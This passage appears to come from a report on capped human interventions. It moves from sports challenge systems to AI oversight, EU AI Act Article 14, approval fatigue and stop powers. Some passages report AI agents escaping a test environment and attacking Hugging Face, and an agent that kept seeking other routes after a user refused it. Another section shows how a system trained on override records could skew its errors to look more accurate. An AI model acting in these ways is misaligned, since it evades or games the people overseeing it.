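The policy does better than the players, despite a lower success rate, because it takes more chances on valuable calls and ignores some easy but trivial ones. It makes about 1.5 more challenges per game but wins only 0.2 more. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement comes from challenges by the team at bat.

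The success rate leaves out the wrong calls that a player lets stand and the value of each correction. In Associated Press figures for catchers, J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia had the highest success rate among those who challenged often, at 81 per cent. William Contreras of Milwaukee succeeded only 57 per cent of the time, but he made the most challenges of any catcher, 185, and prevented the most projected runs, 5.2. Part of Contreras's lead may come from having had more opportunities, which neither the success rate nor the number of runs prevented takes into account.

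Suppose one analyst at the bank reverses only five obvious errors, each of which would have cost 5. That analyst has a perfect record and saves 25. A second analyst takes chances on five large payments and is right only twice, but each of those two errors would have cost 100, so the gross saving is 200. The second analyst helps the bank more as long as each of the three wrong reversals does less than about 58 of harm. A manager who ranked the two by success rate would reward the wrong one and would probably make both more cautious. Abramitzky and colleagues noticed the same mistake in press coverage of tennis, which treated a high success rate as evidence that players used their challenges well.

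The policy has a real but small advantage over the players of 0.084 runs per game (95 per cent interval 0.065 to 0.103), or about 7 runs per team over a 162-game season. The calculation measures the value of corrected calls rather than wins, and it keeps the recorded sequence of pitches fixed, although changing a call would have changed what happened next.

Baseball players recovered about 84 per cent of the runs that the policy did, whereas tennis players captured 97 per cent of their best achievable gain in the chance of winning. The different measures make the two figures only roughly comparable. Baseball players were also new to the system. Aaron Boone, the New York Yankees manager, told the Associated Press that it was "like a new muscle for players to learn".

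### The cost of the cap and the cost of not seeing clearly

The perfect observer recovers two and a half times as many runs as the computed policy under the same quota. A quota that counts only failed challenges never constrains an overseer who is always right.

The gap between the players and the perfect observer is 0.895 runs per game. Better decisions about when to challenge would close only 0.084 runs of it, or 9 per cent. The other 91 per cent remains because players can't see exactly where the ball went, and perhaps also because they don't act consistently on what they do see. The researchers could not separate those two sources of error using the records.

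However, uncertain perception causes that loss only because the number of wrong guesses is limited. A failed challenge leaves the umpire's call as it was, so with unlimited challenges, players could contest every call that went against them and recover all 1.347 runs, however poor their eyesight. But each game has about 146 eligible calls, and reviewing them all at 15 seconds each would take 36 minutes. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested only the actual quota, so it is unclear how many more runs players would recover with three or four challenges.

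The two kinds of harm are easier to separate at the bank, where wrong reversals do damage even without a cap. In the first payments example, the careful analyst left 6 errors without a cap and 15 with a cap of five overrides, where every override counted toward the cap. Imperfect judgement accounts for 6 of the 15, and the cap adds the other 9.

### The errors that players let stand

Baseball players let many clear errors stand in the 2026 season, even when they had challenges left. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 146,725 calls that a team could have challenged and found that players challenged 5 per cent of them. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting team challenged only about 19 to 30 per cent of the time, and the fielding team 31 to 65 per cent.

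One explanation is that these errors are clear only from the tracking data. Lee and colleagues made two predictions of whether each call would be overturned, one using the exact location of the pitch and the other using only what a player could know at the time. The challenge rate varied by only about 6 percentage points over the middle range of the first prediction, but by about 21 over a similar range of the second. Players thus responded much more to the information they had than to the true size of the error.

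Even when that information strongly favoured a challenge, players often didn't make one, and the records don't show why. Some may have thought the call too trivial to risk a challenge on, as Lowe's was under the computed policy. Others may have missed the error or run out of time to decide.

At the same predicted chance of success, teams with one challenge left challenged about as often as teams with two, except when success was very likely, when teams with two challenged somewhat more. The number left matters more in Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' policy. For a correction worth 0.10 runs to the home team's batter at the start of the first inning, the policy requires 47 per cent confidence with two challenges left and 61 per cent with one.

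This doesn't prove that players ignored the value of keeping a challenge in reserve. A team that has already lost one is usually later in the game, when the remaining challenge has fewer possible uses. That may partly offset the added value of a last challenge, and Lee and colleagues' comparison did not hold the inning constant. A fairer test would compare teams with one and two challenges left in the same inning, with similar gains at stake.

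### Curling teams often act too early

Tennis and baseball players challenge too rarely, but curling teams often use a different limited option too early. In mixed doubles curling, two teams slide stones towards a target over eight rounds, called ends. The team that throws last in an end has an advantage and may call a "power play", which moves two stones already on the ice to one side and makes it easier to score. Each team can do this once per game, but not in extra ends.

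A power play poses the same timing problem as a single challenge that is used up whether or not it succeeds, although a power play doesn't correct anyone's decision. In *Pulling the Power Play*, Elder, Hossain and Pipping (2026) used a statistical model to predict the score of each end with and without a power play, then worked backwards from the last end to find the best time to use it.

On average, a power play adds about 0.29 points in the end where a team uses it. In the eighth end, it raises the chance of winning by 8 to 10 percentage points if the score is tied, and by 10 to 11 if the team is one point behind. Elder and colleagues therefore advise teams to save it through the first six ends and almost always use it in the seventh or eighth. A power play is also worth more if the opponent has already used theirs.

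Most teams wait until at least the sixth end to use their power play. But many use it in the fifth or sixth when they should save it according to the model, which lowers their chance of winning by about 2 to 3 percentage points in the worst situations. Teams may have had reasons that the data don't include, such as the condition of the ice.

The different rules may explain why people are too hesitant with challenges and too hasty with power plays, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly. A failed challenge is a public mistake that a player can avoid by not challenging. A power play brings an immediate benefit and cannot be wrong in the same way, while a team that never uses it has visibly wasted it. If this explanation is right, overseers may be too hesitant to intervene when every failure is visible, and too hasty when each intervention brings some benefit and unused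 ones expire.

### From sport to AI oversight

Sport offers the clearest evidence that people can learn to ration interventions. Abramitzky and colleagues attribute the tennis players' good results to frequent practice and quick, reliable feedback, and suggest cautiously that surgeons, pilots and police officers may do similarly well. The bank's analyst often gets no such feedback. The bank could give analysts some practice by having them use a quota on past cases with known outcomes, although those cases might not resemble the next fault.

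The baseball results also suggest that, under a loss-on-failure quota, better information can help much more than better timing. A bank with such a quota might gain more by showing the analyst a customer's recent transactions than by teaching the analyst when to save an override. This doesn't fully apply to a pay-per-use quota, because even a perfectly informed overseer runs out of overrides.

The low thresholds from tennis don't transfer to the bank, because a wrong reversal there does harm of its own. The stakes are also harder to measure. Tennis and baseball researchers can estimate the gain from a correction using thousands of past matches and innings, but nobody has comparable data for rare and serious failures by AI agents.

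Sports challenges also differ from AI overrides in who makes the final decision. In tennis and baseball, a person asks a machine to review another person's decision, and the machine's ruling is final. A human who overrides an AI system replaces the machine's decision with their own, and often no third party can judge who was right. The sports records are therefore better evidence about how people ration requests for review than about the quality of human overrides. A closer parallel to the sports challenges would be a bank customer who could appeal a few automated decisions each year to a reviewer both sides trusted.

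Baseball also lets both sides challenge calls. The batter has a reason to contest wrongly called strikes, and the pitcher and catcher have a reason to contest wrongly called balls, so someone benefits from correcting each kind of error. If the bank's analyst worries about only one kind of error, a quota won't make anyone look for the other.

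## How officiating changed under limited review and under full automation

Tennis and baseball players challenge only a small share of umpires' calls, but umpires can't know in advance which ones, so the possibility of a challenge can influence every close call.

### Tennis umpires before and after 2006

Hawk-Eye recorded some matches for television before players could challenge calls, so researchers can compare umpires' decisions with and without the threat of review. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025) combined these recordings with the challenge records that Abramitzky and colleagues had collected. The combined data cover 109 matches from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. About 16,800 balls in these matches bounced within 100 millimetres of a line.

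Before review was introduced, umpires misjudged 13.9 per cent of these close balls. Afterwards, the rate was 8 per cent lower, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between points and matches, the drop could have been due to chance. The change was much clearer for the closest balls.

| Where the ball landed | Change in umpires' mistake rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Anywhere within 100 mm of a line | −1.1 (could be zero) |
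| Up to 20 mm outside | +8.5 |
| Up to 20 mm inside | −4.1 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside | −7.7 |

Mistakes on balls just outside the line rose by 34 per cent because umpires called more balls in. Of the balls within 20 millimetres of a line, they called 42.8 per cent in before review was introduced and 49 per cent afterwards. They became no better at judging whether the closest balls were in or out, but they wanted stronger evidence before calling one out.

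Umpires' mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves landing within 20 millimetres of a line, but fell by 2.3 points on other shots landing within 100 millimetres. Umpires know roughly when and where a serve will land, so they were probably already concentrating hard on serves and had little room to improve. The threat of a public correction may have made them more attentive on other shots.

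Challenges still made the final decisions much more accurate. Players challenged a little over 40 per cent of the umpires' mistakes on close balls, and the share of close balls with a wrong final call fell from 13.9 to about 7 per cent, mostly because of overturned calls. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions had become "way better" (*AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?*, 2024).

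### The cost of stopping a point

Tennis umpires had a reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball in over wrongly calling it out. If an umpire calls an out ball in, a successful challenge gives the point to the challenger, which is the right result. But if the umpire calls a good ball out, play stops and the rally can't resume from the same position. After a successful challenge, the umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, then either award the point or order a replay, and either decision may infuriate one of the players.

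Almog and colleagues used a model of attention to estimate how much this difference matters. In the model, paying more attention takes effort but gives the umpire a more reliable impression of where the ball landed. The umpire also chooses how sure to be before calling a ball out. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, and a mistake that stands is worth 0. A mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth $1 + c$, where 1 is the value of reaching the right result and $c$ is a negative number representing the penalty for being corrected in public.

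Almog and colleagues first used calls from before the introduction of review to estimate how much effort attention takes, then calculated which values of $c$ would explain the later calls. They got −0.90 for balls wrongly called in and −1.37 for balls wrongly called out. An overturned "in" call is therefore worth 0.10 to the umpire, about the same as a mistake that stands. An overturned "out" call is worth −0.37, which is worse than if it had stood. Being overturned widens the gap in value between a correct call and a wrong "out" call from 1 to 1.37, so they conclude that umpires came to care 37 per cent more about this kind of error.

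That figure applies to the mistakes that players challenge, which were about 45 per cent of the balls wrongly called out. Averaged over all such mistakes, the cost rises by $0.45 \times 0.37$, or about 17 per cent, while the average cost of wrongly calling a ball in falls slightly, to 0.96. An umpire who used to call a ball out whenever that seemed more likely than not would now need a confidence of

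$$\frac{1.17}{1.17 + 0.96} \approx 55\%.$$

The estimate assumes that umpires cared equally about both errors before 2006. The comparison also has no control group and only seven tournaments without review, so other changes during those years may have contributed. However, a leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that the pool of umpires had stayed much the same. The shift took more than a year to develop fully and was strongest in the early rounds of tournaments, where umpires tend to be less skilled.

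Almog told Kellogg Insight that a similar shift could happen in court. If an algorithm can overrule a judge who grants bail to a dangerous defendant, the judge may release fewer people. The extra errors would be harder to detect than in tennis, because nobody learns how a defendant in jail would have behaved outside.

These results don't show what happens when a quota runs out. Tennis players very rarely used up their challenges, so umpires almost always faced a possible correction.

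### Baseball umpires and the new strike zone

Lee and colleagues, whose work on players' challenges appears above, also analysed 4.1 million ball and strike calls that umpires made from 2015 to August 2026, late in the first season with challenges. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply. They then projected the 2015 to 2025 trends into 2026 and compared the projections with the actual calls.

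In 2026, umpires called a smaller zone than the trend predicted, closer to the automated system's. The boundary moved inwards at the bottom and on both sides, while the top stayed within the predicted range. Calls switched from balls to strikes at the boundary about as sharply as predicted. As in tennis, umpires seem to have changed how much evidence they required without seeing the ball any better than the trend predicted.

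The next table shows umpires' error rates, measured against the automated zone, on pitches within 3 inches of an edge. It covers three of the study's six pitch types.

| Type of pitch | Outside pitches called strikes, 2015–25 | Outside pitches called strikes, 2026 | Inside pitches called balls, 2015–25 | Inside pitches called balls, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
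| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Across all six pitch types, umpires called strikes on 33 to 51 per cent fewer outside pitches, which accounts for most of the fall in errors. Errors on inside pitches mostly stayed about the same, but they rose by 36 per cent for changeups, which are slower pitches meant to look like fastballs.

The strike zone shrank mainly because umpires made different initial calls, not because more calls were overturned. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How* (2026) measured the area in which umpires were more likely to call a strike than a ball. For a six-foot batter, it shrank from about 454 square inches in the opening weeks of 2025 to 439 in the same weeks of 2026. Replacing every challenged call with the umpire's original decision made almost no difference to these figures, since players challenged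 at most about 5 per cent of calls.

Individual corrections had only a brief effect. When a challenge turned a ball into a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. When one turned a strike into a ball, the zone seemed to shrink at that edge, but this could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues detected neither effect at the start of the umpire's next game, although small effects may have lasted. They compared overturned calls with challenged calls that stood, which is weaker evidence than an experiment because the two kinds of call may differ in other ways.

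Nobody can say how much of the season-long change is due to challenges, because MLB redefined the strike zone in the same year. The old zone was three-dimensional and depended on the batter's stance. The new one is a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, and its top and bottom depend only on the batter's height. Umpires might have called fewer strikes under the new definition even without challenges. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same rectangle, so the redefinition doesn't distort their measurements. But all umpires got the new zone and challenges at the same time, so no group experienced only one of the changes.

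The trend had also begun to shift a year earlier. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that MLB tightened its grading of umpires in 2025 and that umpires then called more balls. A straight line fitted to 11 seasons captures little of a change that began in the last of them. Published accuracy scores don't settle the matter either, because the zone used to calculate them can change between seasons. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), for example, states that the site uses the new zone from 2026 onwards and the old one for earlier seasons.

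A better test would compare calls within the 2026 season before and after a team ran out of challenges, controlling for inning and score, since the definition of the zone would be the same in both cases. If umpires became more willing to make calls against a team that could no longer contest them, that would be evidence that the threat of review had been affecting their decisions. No known study has made this comparison.

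### Full automation in Korean baseball

Since 2024, a tracking system has made every ball and strike call in the Korea Baseball Organization, and players cannot challenge its decisions. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, studied more than a million pitches from before and after the change.

Human umpires had favored whichever side was behind in the count. On pitches near the edge of the zone, the chance of a called strike rose by 6.1 percentage points if the batter was well ahead, and fell by 6.7 points if the batter already had two strikes. Both tendencies disappeared under automation. So did the value of "framing", a catcher's skill at receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike. Before automation, a catcher one standard deviation better than average at framing gained his team about 4.5 runs a season.

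Under limited review, MLB umpires still changed the strike zone with the count. Lee and colleagues found that they called the largest zone at three balls and no strikes, and the smallest at two strikes and no balls. Occasional challenges can apparently shift the boundary a person applies without making that person's decisions consistent.

Korean pitchers adapted to the machine. It called more strikes in the upper part of the zone than the umpires had, and the share of pitches thrown there or higher rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in 2024. Some of the increase continued an earlier trend, but left-handed pitchers, who had not followed that trend, caught up within a season. Batters did not noticeably change when they swung.

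Spectators seem to want more than accuracy and consistency. In a 2024 MLB survey reported in *Inside Baseball* (2026), 47 per cent of fans preferred challenges, 30 per cent preferred human umpires alone and 23 per cent preferred full automation.

### Wimbledon without challenges

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an automated version of Hawk-Eye in 2025 and ended players' right to challenge. On 6 July, during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone switched off the tracking by mistake. The club said the tracking was off on part of one side of the court for one game (Lethbridge Herald, 2025).

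*Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reports that three points passed before anyone noticed the problem with the electronic system. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, ruled on the first two without the system. On the third, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out, and the system did not call it. Helwerth stopped play and had the point replayed. Kartal won the replay and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

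With no player challenges or video review available, Helwerth could still have called the ball out himself. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, assumed that he hadn't seen it properly. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he thought it was out. Two other officials should have told him that the system was off, but neither did.

Feng Li of Bayes Business School, in an article posted by Armstrong (2025), argues that the lack of a formal challenge or human override left the system brittle. Helwerth had the authority to decide, but he lacked a clear view of the ball and a warning that the tracking was off. The old kind of challenge would not have helped, because it relied on the same tracking. Players needed a source of evidence that would still work when Hawk-Eye didn't, such as ordinary video.

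The club responded by removing operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually, according to BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025). This prevents the same mistake, but it may also make it harder to stop the system deliberately if it starts making wrong calls. A separate system failure that year forced the replay of a point in a quarterfinal, according to *The All England Club says video review is coming to six courts*.

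Wimbledon introduced video review in 2026, only for the umpire's own judgements, such as whether a ball bounced twice. Players can request as many video reviews as they like, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon video review technology will be available on six courts*. Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) reports that they still can't challenge automated line calls.

### Could training on overrides shift an AI system's errors?

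An AI system might develop a bias like the tennis umpires' if its developers trained it on the record of overrides. The training could reward the system for avoiding whichever errors the overseer corrects most often, so the bias would not depend on embarrassment. No known study has tested this.

Suppose the bank trains its payments system to minimise the number of decisions that the analyst reverses. The analyst never reverses a correct decision, but catches half of the fraudulent payments that the system approves and only a tenth of the genuine payments that it blocks. If a payment has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, approving it leads to a reversal with probability $0.5p$, and blocking it with probability $0.1(1-p)$. The system would therefore learn to block a payment when

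$$p > \frac{0.1}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 17\%.$$

If blocking a genuine payment is as harmful as allowing a fraudulent one, the system should block only payments that are more likely than not to be fraudulent. But it would block too many genuine payments, and the falling number of overrides would make it look more accurate.

A quota could distort the record further. An analyst who saves five overrides a month for the largest errors leaves most small ones uncorrected. If training treats every decision the analyst didn't override as correct, the system will learn to repeat those small errors. But the effect might be weak, since the analyst would reverse at most 60 of the system's 12,000 decisions a year.

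The bank could avoid much of this bias by having someone check a random sample of all decisions, including those the analyst left alone, and training the system on the results. The checks need not count against the quota, because they wouldn't change any decisions.

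## Law and governance: may the right to stop an AI system run out?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most directly relevant law. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them. The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's payments system may well fall outside the list. Suppose the bank also has an AI system for a use that is on the list, deciding individuals' loan applications, and the analyst may reverse up to five of its decisions a month.

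### Could a cap comply with Article 14?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A cap built into the software conflicts with the plain meaning of "any particular situation". If the button for reversing a decision stops working after five uses, the sixth doubtful loan is a situation in which the analyst can't reverse the decision. An unlimited stop button wouldn't make up for this, because the article lists stopping the system and reversing its decisions as separate powers.

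A defender of caps could reply that overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. Herrmann also notes that, according to earlier EU guidelines, human intervention in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. These points could justify checking only some decisions, or giving different staff different powers. But they are a weak reason to block an override after the analyst has found an error, since the aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

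The bank could instead leave the button working and impose the cap as a workplace rule. Article 26 would then matter more, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An analyst who has used up the quota has no authority over the sixth loan. No court has ruled on these questions, but the bank might still comply if a colleague could promptly reverse the decision on that loan, since neither article requires one person to hold every power.

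A cap makes even less sense for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A reviewer who had run out of overrides would have to confirm a match they believed was wrong.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but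 those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 14, and could use them to state whether a limit on overrides is ever acceptable. International standards may take longer. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026 that the standards body ISO was far from finishing its standard on the subject.

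### Approval fatigue and the case for a cap

The best governance argument for a cap starts from the fact that people who may question every decision often rarely use that right. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. Such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

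Users of AI coding agents can come to approve requests routinely. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. However, Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects.

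*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in records of real work by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

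Some users stop reviewing approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

A cap might restore some meaning to review. If the analyst has only five overrides, the bank can require a written reason for each and have a senior colleague read them all, which would be impractical with a hundred. A quota might also reassure staff who are afraid to disagree with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that operators may hesitate to override a system because it could later prove right. An allowance of five would show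 staff that the bank expects some overrides. But it could also make them more hesitant, as tennis players seemed to challenge too little when every failure was public.

However, the evidence on fatigue doesn't support a cap on overrides. The testers approved too much, and limiting their refusals would not have helped them notice a dangerous command. The number of requests presumably tired them, and a cap on refusals would not reduce that number. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. This is a better reason to limit how often an AI system asks for approval than to limit how often a human may refuse.

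A cap on refusals would also be easy to use up by accident. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and found that the agent kept trying other ways to proceed. If each refusal had counted against a quota, the interviewee would have used up several by objecting to the same thing.

The accountability argument is stronger, but the bank could require a reason for every override without limiting the number of overrides, and have the senior colleague read a random sample. Green instead proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and get public approval. A quota on overrides of loan decisions would be hard to justify by that standard today, because the only field trial of a numerical cap concerned stock in vending machines.

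### The sixth applicant

Suppose the loan system wrongly refuses 20 people in a month and the analyst has already reversed five of the refusals. A sixth applicant complains, and the analyst agrees that the refusal was a mistake. Under a strict quota of five, the analyst cannot reverse it.

The strongest objection to capping overrides is that an applicant's claim to a correct decision is no weaker because five other people complained first. This objection holds however well the quota performs on average. EU data-protection law reflects the same idea. When an organisation relies on a contract or a person's consent to make a fully automated decision with serious effects, that person has the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. Those rights have little value if the reviewer can't change the decision.

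The EDPS gives an example of such powerless oversight. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. An analyst who has used up their quota is in the same position until the end of the month. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, which requires the power to act before or during the decision. The analyst could still exercise oversight by watching and reporting, but would no longer have control.

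The analyst might still get the blame. Laux uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a technology's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the bank caps overrides, it should accept responsibility for the errors the cap leaves uncorrected.

Institutions ration attention in other ways. A busy court makes people wait, but it doesn't dismiss a claim just because it has already upheld five that month. The US Supreme Court refuses to hear most of the cases brought to it, but the parties have usually had a trial and an appeal already. By analogy, a bank could more easily defend limiting second reviews than first ones.

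The objection is also weaker when an override harms the person affected. The bank could let the analyst reverse any number of refusals, since this helps applicants, but only five approvals, since this takes a loan away. The vending-machine trial likewise capped changes in only one direction. A one-way cap works less well where leniency puts somebody else at risk, as in bail decisions.

### Emergencies and the power to stop

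A quota on system-level stops is much harder to defend than one on overrides. Evidence suggests that people stop AI systems too rarely. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models independently classify reports of harm caused by AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Incident reports probably overstate the problem, since a system that someone stops in time may cause no harm worth reporting.

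Perez found that when a stop was possible but didn't happen, the legal or institutional authority to stop the system was mostly what was missing for economic, informational and societal harms, while the technical means were mostly missing for physical harms and AI agents. Perez also examined 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

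Permission to stop a system is not enough either, because people may not use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. All of them had an unlimited right to stop the escalator, and a limit would only have given them another reason to hesitate.

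It can also be unclear what a quota on stops should count. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A quota would need a rule for whether this counted as one intervention or 700, and Hugging Face had no time to settle that question during the intrusion.

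On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A stop button that can run out is incompatible with that principle. The implications for routine overrides are less clear. If the analyst has used all five overrides but a manager can still intervene, humans remain in control even though the analyst does not.

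### How other legal quotas have worked

Constitutions and courts already ration some exceptional powers. Article 49.3 of the French constitution lets the prime minister pass a bill through the National Assembly without a vote on it, unless the Assembly brings down the government with a motion of no confidence. Michel Rocard's government used the article 28 times between 1988 and 1991. A 2008 reform limited its use to one bill per parliamentary session, but exempted budget and social-security financing bills.

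Élisabeth Borne's government, which had no majority, still used Article 49.3 23 times in 2022 and 2023, mostly on bills exempt from the cap. In March 2023, it passed a rise in the pension age by including it in a social-security financing bill, and the Constitutional Council allowed this. The total reflects the lack of a majority more than evasion, since the government needed a budget every year. But the pension reform shows how a government can use an exemption to get around a cap. The risk of a no-confidence vote may restrain governments more than the limit does. Michel Barnier's government fell in such a vote in December 2024 after using Article 49.3 on a social-security bill.

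Jury selection in the United States combines limited and unlimited objections. A lawyer can have any number of potential jurors removed by persuading the judge that each one is biased. Each side also has a limited number of peremptory challenges, which remove a juror without a stated reason. In most federal felony trials, the prosecution gets six and the defence ten.

Limiting the number of peremptory challenges has not ensured that lawyers use them fairly. The US Supreme Court banned challenges based on race in 1986, but *A Stubborn Legacy*, by Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien (2012), found that prosecutors in 173 later capital trials in North Carolina removed 53 per cent of eligible Black jurors and 26 per cent of the others. Capping how often people can use a power does not control whom they use it against. England and Wales cut the number of peremptory challenges from seven to three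 in 1977 and abolished them in 1988, and Canada and Arizona have since abolished them too.

For the bank, the jury rules suggest limiting only the overrides that nobody else has to approve.

### Capping overrides but not stops

A compromise would cap routine overrides, leave stops uncapped and let a second reviewer approve more overrides on request. In the first payments example, the hasty analyst wanted to make 40 reversals and the careful analyst 18. Under the compromise, each would make the five most promising reversals without approval and refer the rest to the reviewer. The table shows the total errors per month if the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the justified requests and 20 per cent of the unjustified ones.

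| | No cap | Five overrides only | Five overrides, then a second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty analyst | 28 | 17 | 10.8 |
| Careful analyst | 6 | 15 | 5.5 |

With these invented figures, the compromise does better than either alternative for both analysts, but most of the improvement comes from the second opinion. If the analysts had no free overrides and referred every case, the totals would be 10.4 and 6.0, almost the same as under the compromise. The quota mainly spares the reviewer five requests a month and lets the analyst act immediately on the clearest errors.

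The outcome then depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer approves every request, the bank is back to the results in the first column, and if the reviewer never answers, it gets those in the second. The hasty analyst would send 35 requests a month, and a reviewer can start approving them routinely.

The reviewer must also answer before the damage is done. The sixth override could take effect at once as a temporary hold that lapses if the reviewer rejects it. A loan applicant can usually wait a day for the answer, but the bank would have to decide how much delay it could accept for a payment.

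Gaube and colleagues describe compliance officers, who enforce legal duties, as well as front-line staff and developers. A compliance officer would be a better second reviewer than a developer with a stake in the system. The developers should still see the requests, because a sudden increase may be the first sign of a faulty update.

Whether this arrangement would satisfy Article 14 probably depends on how fast and independent the reviewer is. If the reviewer could refuse a justified override to save money, the sixth applicant would be no better off than under a strict cap.

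### Misusing an uncapped stop

An unlimited power to stop the loan system gives the analyst a way around the quota. The analyst could halt the system just before it approves a particular application, decide the case by hand, and restart the system. To prevent this, the bank could define a stop as a pause that doesn't let the person who ordered it decide any case. Someone else would handle urgent applications during the pause.

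Other misuses would include stopping a system to put pressure on its developer, or keeping it off after the reason for the stop has gone. A mistaken stop made in good faith should not count as misuse. If overseers were punished for every false alarm, they would learn to wait until they were certain, and the bank would in effect have a cap on stops even without an official one.

The bank can control misuse without counting stops. It could require anyone who orders a stop to record the reason immediately, preserve the relevant data and submit to a review within a day. The review would decide whether the system should restart, but the power to stop it again would remain. Anyone who abused the power could lose it, provided someone else took over the role at once.

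A dispute from June 2026 shows why recorded reasons matter. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a new safeguard against the bypass. Without the government's full reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or an overreaction. Limiting the government to one such order a year would not have helped them judge.

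### When an AI system holds the interventions

The arguments change when an AI system does the overriding, as with the bank's assistant, which may hold up to five of the clerks' payments a month. Article 14 protects people's power over AI systems, not the reverse, so it gives no reason to object to that cap.

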